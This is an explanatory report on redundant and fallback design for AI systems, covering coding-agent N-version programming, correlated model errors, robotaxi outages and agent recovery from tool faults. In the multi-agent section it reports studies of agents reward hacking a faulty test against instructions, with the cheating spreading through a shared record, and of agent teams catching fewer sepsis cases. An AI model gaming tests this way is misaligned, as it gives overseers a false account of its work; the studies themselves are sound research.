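These four situations would look the same in an acceptance trial if the results gave only each model's average. In the last one, voting does harm because two wrong assistants usually outvote a correct one on the hard cases.

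*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the extra term becomes the covariance between the two θs. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. This is the theoretical case for pairing a language model with a very different kind of system. Littlewood and Miller found no similarly simple rule for choosing the best methods when two out of three versions have to agree.

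In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reported clear evidence that design diversity brings some improvement, but no agreement on how much. They considered it hard to work out how reliable any particular redundant system is.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming stayed rare because hiring three teams costs about three times as much as hiring one. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software by themselves, make extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million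 more tests.

At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to one mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, this circle can be enormous, so the program reports that the points don't fit when they do. Changing the programming language or the agent system did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

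Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group vote:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million tests | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Worst result, failures per million | 10,469 | 419 |

The paper calls this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting removed two-thirds of the failures, reducing them from 387 to 131 per million. But if the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced them to about 0.45 per million.

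Much of the improvement also came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for groups of three. A longer acceptance test might have achieved nearly as much as the voting, with lower operating costs. None of the admitted programs written by OpenAI's Codex, one of the agent systems, failed. Nobody could have known this before the test, but it suggests that choosing a good version can matter more than combining several.

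### Less than half of the promised gain

A larger study in July 2026 supports that suggestion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then measured the gain from a majority vote among the remaining programs as a fraction of the gain expected if those programs failed independently.

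The average program was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote among three programs and 91% for a vote among five. Voting delivered 43% of the expected gain with three programs and 44% with five. When all the programs came from the same model, those shares fell to 27% with three and 24% with five. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference.

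The strongest pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97% when their programs voted together, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. This is partly because a weaker partner can outvote a stronger one, even when their failures are independent. For example, if one system fails 2% of the time and two others each fail 20% of the time, all independently, a majority of the three fails 4.6% of the time, more than twice as often as the best one alone.

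Programs can also look more diverse than they are. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same fault, a shortcut that ignored how values were arranged on a grid. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, than on ordinary ones. This is bad for safety because designers add redundancy largely to handle unusual situations.

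The problems came from programming contests, and none of the twelve models was among the strongest available in 2026. Newer models would probably solve more of the problems, but that alone would not show that their remaining errors were independent.

### Do language models give the same wrong answers?

The clinic's assistants would judge patients' descriptions, not write code, so evidence about answering questions is more relevant to the clinic. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, five times each, and scored each pair of models on how often both gave the same wrong answer. A score of 0 means this happened no more often than chance, and 1 means that whenever either model was wrong, the other gave the same wrong answer. The average score was about 0.14.

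They also tried to use the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts to predict which pairs would share errors. Differences in the meaning of those answers didn't help, since pairs whose answers differed most had almost the same average score as pairs whose answers were most alike.

A measure based on file compression did better. If two texts follow similar patterns, a compression program can store both in little more space than one. After correcting for how often each character appears, Tieman and Markou found an average score of 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. The relation was fairly weak, but it held on all ten sets of questions. A deployer could use such a measure to shortlist candidates for a second model without access to their weights or training data. They did not test whether models chosen this way vote more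 accurately together, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

Whether stronger models share more errors is unsettled. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that Goel and colleagues found models' mistakes become more alike as their capability rises, and argued that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models. But Nogueira and colleagues found that, for code, the failures of the stronger models they tested overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided the simple errors that weaker ones had in common.

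The two results use different tasks and different measures, so both may be right. Models can also become more similar without failing together more often. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and are both wrong on 2%, so one-fifth of each model's errors are shared. Their successors each get 3% wrong and are both wrong on 1.5%. Half of each model's errors are now shared, but the pair fails together less often. The number of patients both models miss is what matters to the clinic. Similarity mainly determines whether the second model is worth paying for.

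### Agents that see each other's work

The programs and models discussed so far each worked alone. Teams of AI agents usually share files and messages, which gives errors another way to spread.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents could pass only if they cheated by writing code to suit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Most of the experiments described here used agents running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed.

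Copying between agents can cancel the benefit of a majority vote. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time and work in isolation, at least two of them cheat on about 1.4% of problems. If they instead work one after another and each sees the earlier agents' work, at least one of the other two almost certainly copies the first agent whenever it cheats. The majority then cheats on at least 7% of problems, about as often as a single agent.

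Vaid had an AI reviewer read the agents' code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. The reviewer was effective at checking each piece of work but did little to stop cheating from spreading between agents, because the rejected code stayed where the others could read it.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning cut that to 12 and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that the cheat had passed. Limiting what agents pass on also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the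 rate was 39%. The choice of model mattered too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

Agents can also fail to check one another because each assumes that safety is another agent's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager divided it among eight coders that all used the same model.

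With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the software written by the team than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Because the goals conflicted, a lower score partly reflects a choice to save money, but a hospital is unlikely to want that choice to depend on how many agents wrote the software.

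More reviewing did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Transcripts suggested that the gap arose because agents in teams less often ran the complete program on patient data and less often tried to fix the dangers they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though much less consistently in the news task. Another language model classified the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its classifications.

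The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. In most cases this restored teams to about the safety of a single agent but no higher, so the eight coders still did not provide eight layers of protection. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

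### When a second system is worth its cost

A deployer should first measure how often both systems miss the same cases. The clinic could run a second model on the same conversations for four weeks without acting on its outputs. In that time the assistant misses about 80 urgent patients. If the second model also misses 24 of them, the overlap is 30%, give or take about 10 points. A clinic that treated a case as urgent when either model flagged it would then miss 6 patients a week. That is 30 times the 0.2 expected if the errors were independent, but 14 fewer than the assistant misses alone. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for checking AI-written code, which divides how often a checker misses flaws introduced by the writer by how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. A value well above 1 means that the checker is much more likely to miss the writer's flaws than other flaws.

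Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. The clinic can measure how much its two systems' failures overlap only because its assistant fails often.

If the overlap is large, a second model from a different company may not reduce it much. Ghanem points out that such models often learn from the same public data, and recommends checks that work differently, such as fixed rules or mathematical proofs, for the kinds of fault they cover. A check that uses different information can also help. A program that looks at a patient's age, medicines and previous admissions does not depend on how the patient describes a symptom in the chat, so it would still work if the chat software cut the message short.

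The systems must also form their judgements separately, each giving its answer before it sees the other's. A second model or a nurse who reads the assistant's conclusion first may simply agree with it. In a team of agents, rejected work should not stay in the shared record.

Finally, the voter should be simple, because every decision passes through it. If three independent assistants each fail 1% of the time and the voter fails 0.1% of the time, the whole system fails about 0.13% of the time, and the voter causes most of those failures. If the voter is itself a language model that chooses wrongly 1% of the time, the clinic would do slightly better with one assistant and no voter. A few lines of code can count "urgent" and "routine" labels but can't check whether two paragraphs of medical advice agree, so the clinic should use the labels for the vote rather than the text.

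Even a well-designed pair of models may not be the best use of the money. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the best single model before building a group, and the clinic could instead spend the money for a second model on nurses who phone patients marked routine. Knight and Leveson expected that most projects could afford to duplicate only their most critical functions. In the clinic, the critical function is deciding whether a patient is urgent or routine, not wording every reply.

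## What should the system do when a part fails?

When a comparator or monitor detects an error, the system can stop, continue with reduced service, or continue with full service on spare equipment. The right choice depends mainly on how dangerous it is to stop.

### Stopping, reduced service and full service

A safe state is a condition that the system can enter after a fault and that leaves an acceptable level of risk. For software that screens loan applications, being switched off is usually a safe state. Applicants then wait a day or two for a loan officer, and occasionally someone loses the chance to buy a house because of the delay, but a faulty model that keeps running can refuse hundreds of people before anyone notices.

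The clinic's triage assistant can't safely shut down when a part fails, because about 12 urgent patients an hour write to it and nobody phones them if it stops. Switching off the driving software in a moving car is one of the most dangerous things the system can do.

| System | If it simply stops | Better response to a fault | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan screener | Applicants wait | Stop and pass applications to loan officers | Hours or days |
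| Triage assistant | Urgent patients get no call | Continue with reduced service, using fixed rules and nurses | Minutes |
| Car in traffic | Other vehicles may hit it, or it may block an ambulance | Keep steering and braking until it is out of the way | Seconds or less |

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports federal investigators' finding that the system was turned off by a diagnostic check that could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The check was the faulty part, and shutting down in response to its false alarm caused the crash.

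A system that must keep working in full after a part fails needs spare equipment that can do the whole job, and the spare must not fail for the same reason as the original. Designers can leave out the spare when the larger system can manage without the faulty part, as the Airbus A310 could without its slats and flaps.

It is less clear whether a car that stops in a traffic lane has reached a safe state. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 car must reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He says a car that waits for remote help in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over. California now requires manufacturers to describe how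 their cars reach a minimal risk condition and how they come to a controlled stop if they can't reach one.

### Switching to a simpler system

The Simplex architecture is an established design for moving from a capable but unproven system to a trusted one. It has three parts:

- The complex controller does the job in normal operation. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it is always safe.
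- The safety controller is simple enough to verify, though it may perform much worse.
- The decision module monitors the system and determines which controller is in charge.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The manoeuvre works the same way whatever put the aircraft on course for the ground, so nobody has to diagnose the fault first.

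The decision module also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) separates the condition for returning from the one that triggers the fallback. If a car switched to its safety controller at a gap of 43 metres and back again at 43.1, it could alternate between its normal and safety controllers many times a minute. A stricter condition for returning, such as a gap of 60 metres for several seconds, prevents this.

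### Switching while recovery is still possible

A fallback is useful only if it takes over in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a state as recoverable if the safety controller can keep the system within its safety limits from that state onward. A state can be safe now without being recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres behind a stationary lorry, has not hit anything yet, but if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. It would hit the lorry at 36 km/h, however good its safety controller was.

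The decision module must also switch slightly before the car reaches the edge of the recoverable region, because the car keeps moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which adds a margin for the most the state could change before the next check. Suppose the decision module checks every tenth of a second and the complex controller could be accelerating the car at 2 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car could have covered another 2 metres and would need 40.8 metres to stop. The decision module must therefore hand over if the gap is less than about 42.8 metres.

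Larger margins cause more unnecessary switches. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that switching conditions calculated in advance take little computation to check, but they depend on the accuracy of the underlying mathematics and can be stricter than necessary. Other designs do more of the calculation during operation, and some return to a stored safe plan if the calculation takes too long.

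The guarantee in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* holds only if the safety controller and the decision module work correctly. They also need accurate information about the surroundings, which the Cruise car lacked when it pulled over. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the idea to perception, pairing a machine-learning system that recognises objects with a safety component. It favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor over identical copies.

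The method only partly applies to the clinic because there is no equation for the point at which a wrongly triaged patient can no longer recover, as there is for a car's stopping distance. The clinic can still use the principle by asking clinicians how long an urgent patient can safely wait, then subtracting the time nurses need to respond.

### A telescope with four levels

A system can have several fallbacks, each simpler than the last. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe a language-model system that has controlled a solar telescope at Ganyu, on the Chinese coast, since April 2026. The site's network connection can fail, so the design has four levels:

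| Level | Who or what decides | When it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote language model (MiniMax M2.7), advised by AI agents that assess clouds, image quality and solar activity | Normal operation |
| 1 | Smaller model on site (Qwen3.6-27B), with plain data summaries from the agents | The remote model is unreachable |
| 2 | The telescope's older rule-based scheduler | The local model fails too |
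| 3 | A human observer | Everything else has failed |

A monitor repeatedly contacts the remote model. After three failed attempts in a row, each with a five-second limit, the system moves to level 1. The whole switch takes less than 60 seconds, which is fast enough for a telescope because it loses at most a minute of observations, but a car at 72 km/h would travel up to 1.2 kilometres in that time.

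The system leaves level 0 after three failed calls in a row but returns after a single success, so an unreliable connection could cause repeated switching. If each attempt independently fails half the time, it takes 14 attempts on average to get three failures in a row, but only two to get a success. Requiring three successes in a row would make the system wait longer before using the connection normally again.

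The evidence is weakest for Level 1. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not benchmarked the local model against the remote one, because the station lacks the necessary graphics hardware. They still write that the system never performs below the level of the old scheduler, which had run for two and a half years. Their safety design supports a narrower claim, that a model error is unlikely to damage the telescope, because six layers, from limits on the model's output to mechanical stops, check or constrain each command. But a command can stay within every limit and still be a poor choice of observation, and nobody has shown that the local model chooses better than the rules do.

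The gap matters more because the planned production version will have no outside connection, so the local model will be the normal controller. Until someone has tested the local model, moving directly from level 0 to level 2 would be more cautious.

The monitor also detects only a missing response. If the remote model answers promptly but badly, the system stays at level 0.

### The San Francisco blackout

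On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected about 130,000 residents (Reuters, *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles*, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the area, where Waymo was running its driverless taxis.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases, though, a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. The employee gives advice but does not drive the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

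Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and cars waited at dark intersections because answers came late. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

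Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so they could usually handle them. But between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and employees or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

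The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops, not vehicles. According to its account of a March 2026 city hearing, at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and a car obstructed firefighters at the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

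Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts first suspected Waymo's cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo says that too many requests arrived at once. If so, the cars and the connection worked, but the human fallback failed.

### Why the backlog grew

Suppose 20 remote employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening 30 requests a minute arrive, and few cars wait long. If a blackout raises this to 50, the backlog after t minutes is

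(50 − 40) × t

After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. Five more employees would stop the backlog from growing but would not reduce it. Even if requests fell back to 30 a minute, the original 20 employees would need another half hour to clear the backlog.

This simple calculation leaves out feedback. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the backlog eventually levels off, but by then much of the fleet has stopped. Stopped cars also block others, as Smith noticed in pictures of robotaxis during the blackout. Smith suggested that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival might spend their time on cars that can't move until someone frees the one in front.

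The average load would have given little warning of the problem, which was how many requests arrived at once. Seven thousand crossings between noon and 11 p.m. come to about 11 a minute, which the 20 employees in the example could easily handle even if every crossing produced a request. Waymo did not tell the commission how many requests it received or how many employees were on duty.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the usual number of people available to help its cars at about 70 worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when cars need help at different times, but a blackout makes many need help at once. The clinic has the same weakness. Nurses take over 14 conversations that the assistant could not handle on a normal day, but they will receive 14,300 if the language model goes down for a day.

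Waymo also suspended its service late, which made recovery harder. Requests had surged almost an hour earlier, and by the time of the suspension, cars had to find their way out of congested streets to park. A rule to stop new trips when the backlog exceeded a set limit, such as an average wait of one minute, would have triggered the fallback while the roads were clearer.

### What changed in 2026

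Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as having a blackout. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager who said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at every dark signal. This reduces the number of requests, which works better than hiring more staff for a rare peak. It also removes a human check at some intersections, so Waymo should compare collisions and near misses there with those at intersections where cars still contact staff.

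Rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 require autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some of the rules take effect in stages.

Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations", including how long each lasted and whether several cars from one manufacturer stopped together. But according to the California State Assembly, a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. More than 96% of the long stops during the blackout would not meet that definition. The Public Utilities Commission separately measures stops of two minutes or more that require outside help, which is a better way to tell when the human fallback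 is overloaded.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police knew of no injuries and suspected a system failure had triggered the safety stops. A stop that is reasonable for one car on a quiet street became a hazard when a whole fleet did it on an expressway. China suspended new permits nationwide, then resumed issuing them in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

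In San Francisco, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the crowds after the fireworks on 4 July. Several had run out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The blackout alert would not have helped in either case. Besides preparing for causes it has already seen, a company needs a general plan for a large part of its fleet stopping at once, because new causes will keep appearing.

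### When the supplier's model disappears

If the language model behind the clinic's assistant becomes unavailable, the assistant has a fault, even though nothing at the clinic has changed. A supplier's service that runs 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. At the clinic's average volume, about 5,200 conversations would arrive in those hours.

Short interruptions need only a retry, but retries can make an outage worse. If every customer immediately repeats a failed request three times, a struggling supplier receives up to four times its normal traffic. Software should wait longer after each failure, vary the wait at random so that customers don't all retry at the same time, and switch to the fallback after a fixed number of attempts.

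A model can also become unavailable for non-engineering reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). A 19-day gap alone reduces a year's availability to about 95%. Nurses might cover for the assistant for an afternoon, but they couldn't handle the 270,000 conversations it would miss in 19 days.

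For a gap that long, the clinic needs a second model ready for use. Suppose the spare misses 3% of urgent cases, or 60 patients a week. That is above the clinic's limit of 40, so the clinic should not use it in normal operation. Over 19 days, the spare would miss about 163 patients, compared with about 54 for the usual assistant. The fixed list of warning phrases, which misses 40% of urgent cases, would miss about 2,170 if nobody read the remaining conversations. The clinic should decide beforehand what miss rate it will accept in an emergency and for how long.

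The same government policy might also affect a spare model from another American company. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A downloaded model on the clinic's own computers would avoid that risk, but the clinic would have to maintain the hardware and test the model, a step still missing at the telescope. The clinic could keep its evidence about the spare up to date by sending it a small sample of ordinary conversations each week without acting on the answers.

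### Normal responses with wrong content

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than an outage. A faulty chip calculates a wrong value and reports no error, so the user receives a response that looks normal but has wrong content. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors as an unavoidable part of running large groups of AI processors rather than a rare anomaly. The telescope's monitor could not detect one because it checks only whether the model responds.

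One defence is to add checksums to the calculation, a technique that engineers call algorithm-based fault tolerance. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices. If C = A × B, then adding up each column of A and multiplying the resulting row by B must give the column totals of C. For example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The column totals of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives 62 and 72, which are also the column totals of C. If a faulty chip produced 47 instead of 43, C's first column total would be 66 instead of 62, and the check would fail. This check takes much less computation than repeating the whole multiplication. But real models use rounded numbers, so the totals never match exactly and the designer must allow some difference. The check will miss small errors if the allowed difference is too large, and will raise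 false alarms like the one that shut down Pony.ai's car if it is too small.

A deployer can't usually inspect its supplier's chips, but it can send test questions with known answers. This works well for faults that spoil most answers but often misses rarer ones. Suppose one server in 200 is faulty and the supplier assigns requests at random. A hundred test questions would all miss that server about 61% of the time. The supplier can do better by testing every server directly, but if a chip corrupts only one answer in 1,000, the supplier would have to send that server about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of catching the fault.

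Running an important case again on a different machine and comparing the labels can reveal a hardware error, because identical copies of a model don't normally share a damaged chip. Identical copies do little to protect against errors the model has learned.

### Testing the fallback

A fallback that nobody uses can fail unnoticed, perhaps because a password has expired or the on-call list names a nurse who left last year. The clinic could check for such failures with fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to see what happens. It could start with invented conversations on a separate copy of the system, then repeat the safer tests on the live service at a quiet time with extra nurses present.

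| Injected fault | What should happen | Weakness the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Block the connection to the language model | The phrase list and nurses take over | An alert that reaches nobody |
| Delay every answer by 40 seconds | The same | A monitor that notices errors but not slowness |
| Change some "urgent" labels to "routine" | Questions with known answers raise an alarm | A monitor that checks only whether an answer arrives |
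| Restore the connection for ten seconds, then cut it again | The fallback stays in charge | Repeated switching |

Each test needs a recovery-time target, the longest allowed time between the fault and the return of acceptable service. Suppose the clinic decides that no patient should wait more than 15 minutes for a first reading. Ten conversations arrive each minute. The monitor takes one minute to detect an outage, and 12 on-call nurses need another 15 minutes to log in, by which time 160 conversations are waiting. If each nurse reads one conversation a minute, the backlog shrinks by two a minute and takes 80 minutes to clear.

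The first patient has waited 16 minutes by the time the nurses start, so the clinic misses its target. The same 12 nurses could meet it if they were ready in ten minutes. Adding nurses would not help if they also took 15 minutes to log in. A timed drill would show whether the clinic needs more nurses or needs them ready sooner.

A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. After ten successes in a row, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the fallback fails no more than about one time in four. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row. The clinic can automate 300 tests of the software switch but can't call in its nurses 300 times, so the human part of the fallback will always be tested less.

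Drills must also be large enough. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages, so a test with ten cars would probably have gone well. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. He argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that, after the July stoppage, the mayor called for companies to prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic.

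An earthquake drill should cut the mobile network as well as the power, so that no remote employee can respond at all. It should also have the city's dispatchers call Waymo's hotline when remote staff are busiest.

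## Do AI agents recover safely when their tools fail?

Designers choose a fallback such as the clinic's phrase list in advance, and staff can rehearse it. When a step fails in an AI agent, the language model instead selects the next action based on the error message, so the agent may follow a path that nobody has tested.

Suppose the clinic adds an agent that books follow-up appointments. It looks up the patient's record, finds a free slot, books it and texts the patient. Each step is a tool call, in which the model sends a structured request to other software and receives a result or an error. If the booking fails, the agent might try again, use another department's calendar, or tell the patient that the appointment is booked.

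A successful test of one path is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on its next run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran the same agents on the same tasks twice without any faults, and the two runs left the software in the same final state only 63% of the time.

The right response to a fault also depends on how long it lasts. A permanent fault, such as an expired password, recurs on every call until somebody fixes it. A transient fault, such as a dropped connection, soon disappears by itself. An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts, as when a server is overloaded at busy times. Retrying makes sense after a transient fault and is useless after a permanent one, but the first error message may look the same for both.

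### Agents with broken tools

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) studies which faults are common, using 57,240 discussion threads collected from public projects that connect models to tools. A language model classified the threads, and about a quarter described a failure. Among failures with a clear type and duration, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. About 71% produced an explicit error message, 19% returned wrong or unusable content, and 10% caused a delay or no answer.

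The researchers then injected this mix of faults into agents working on 25 tasks. They used three agent frameworks (the software that carries out the model's tool calls) and two sizes of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. They switched faults on in only 450 of the 1,350 runs, and in 55 of those no fault reached the agent.

With faults switched on, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. More than 90% of these runs still ended with an answer, so most of the fall came from poor answers rather than crashes. The 120-billion-parameter model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

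Agents typically erred by treating a permanent fault as temporary, or as an error in the wording of the request. After 21% of failed calls, the agent tried the same tool again, often with slightly different parameters. In 38 runs it did so at least three times in a row, and in one of those, 12 times. After all three of its tools denied it access, one agent noted that it might lack permission but kept trying until it ran out of turns.

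Other evidence suggests that agents struggle mainly with diagnosing the fault. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-Mini solved 84% of tasks with faulty tools when given a short hint about what was wrong, compared with 52% when given extra computing time instead.

The fall to 3.23 is a poor guide to ordinary use. Discussion threads contain too many permanent faults because people tend to report faults that persist, which is why Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix of faults as a stress test. The injector also applied each permanent fault to every later call to every tool, so switching tools could not help. Both models belong to one family and are well behind the best available in late 2026.

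The scores came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, which sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. It gave 9.3 out of 10 to an agent that converted units from memory without using its tools, and zero to an agent that admitted its map search was unavailable and offered to try another approach. If an agent couldn't look up a patient's allergies, a clinic would much rather it said so than answered from memory.

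### Results for current models

Stronger models do much better than weaker ones when the task can still be finished. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents create an issue and a report in GitLab, a program for managing software projects, while some tool calls failed. In one experiment, 84 of 96 runs could be completed despite the faults. With software that handled some recovery automatically, Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 84 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 83, with one outcome unknown. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, completed 67. The tasks were small and the instructions supplied the exact text to write, so agents may still struggle with longer jobs.

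An unhelpful error message can mislead stronger models more easily than weaker ones. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, simulated an expired login while the agent still had a working login tool. When the message gave only the cause, GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of runs. When the message also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which the agent could not do, GPT-6 Astra recovered in only 6%. It usually stopped and left the repair to the user. The older GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell only from 76% to 58%.

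These figures come from 24 scenarios with three runs each, but they show a risk in upgrading a model. The clinic could install a better model without changing any tools, and the agent could then give up after an error that the old model handled.

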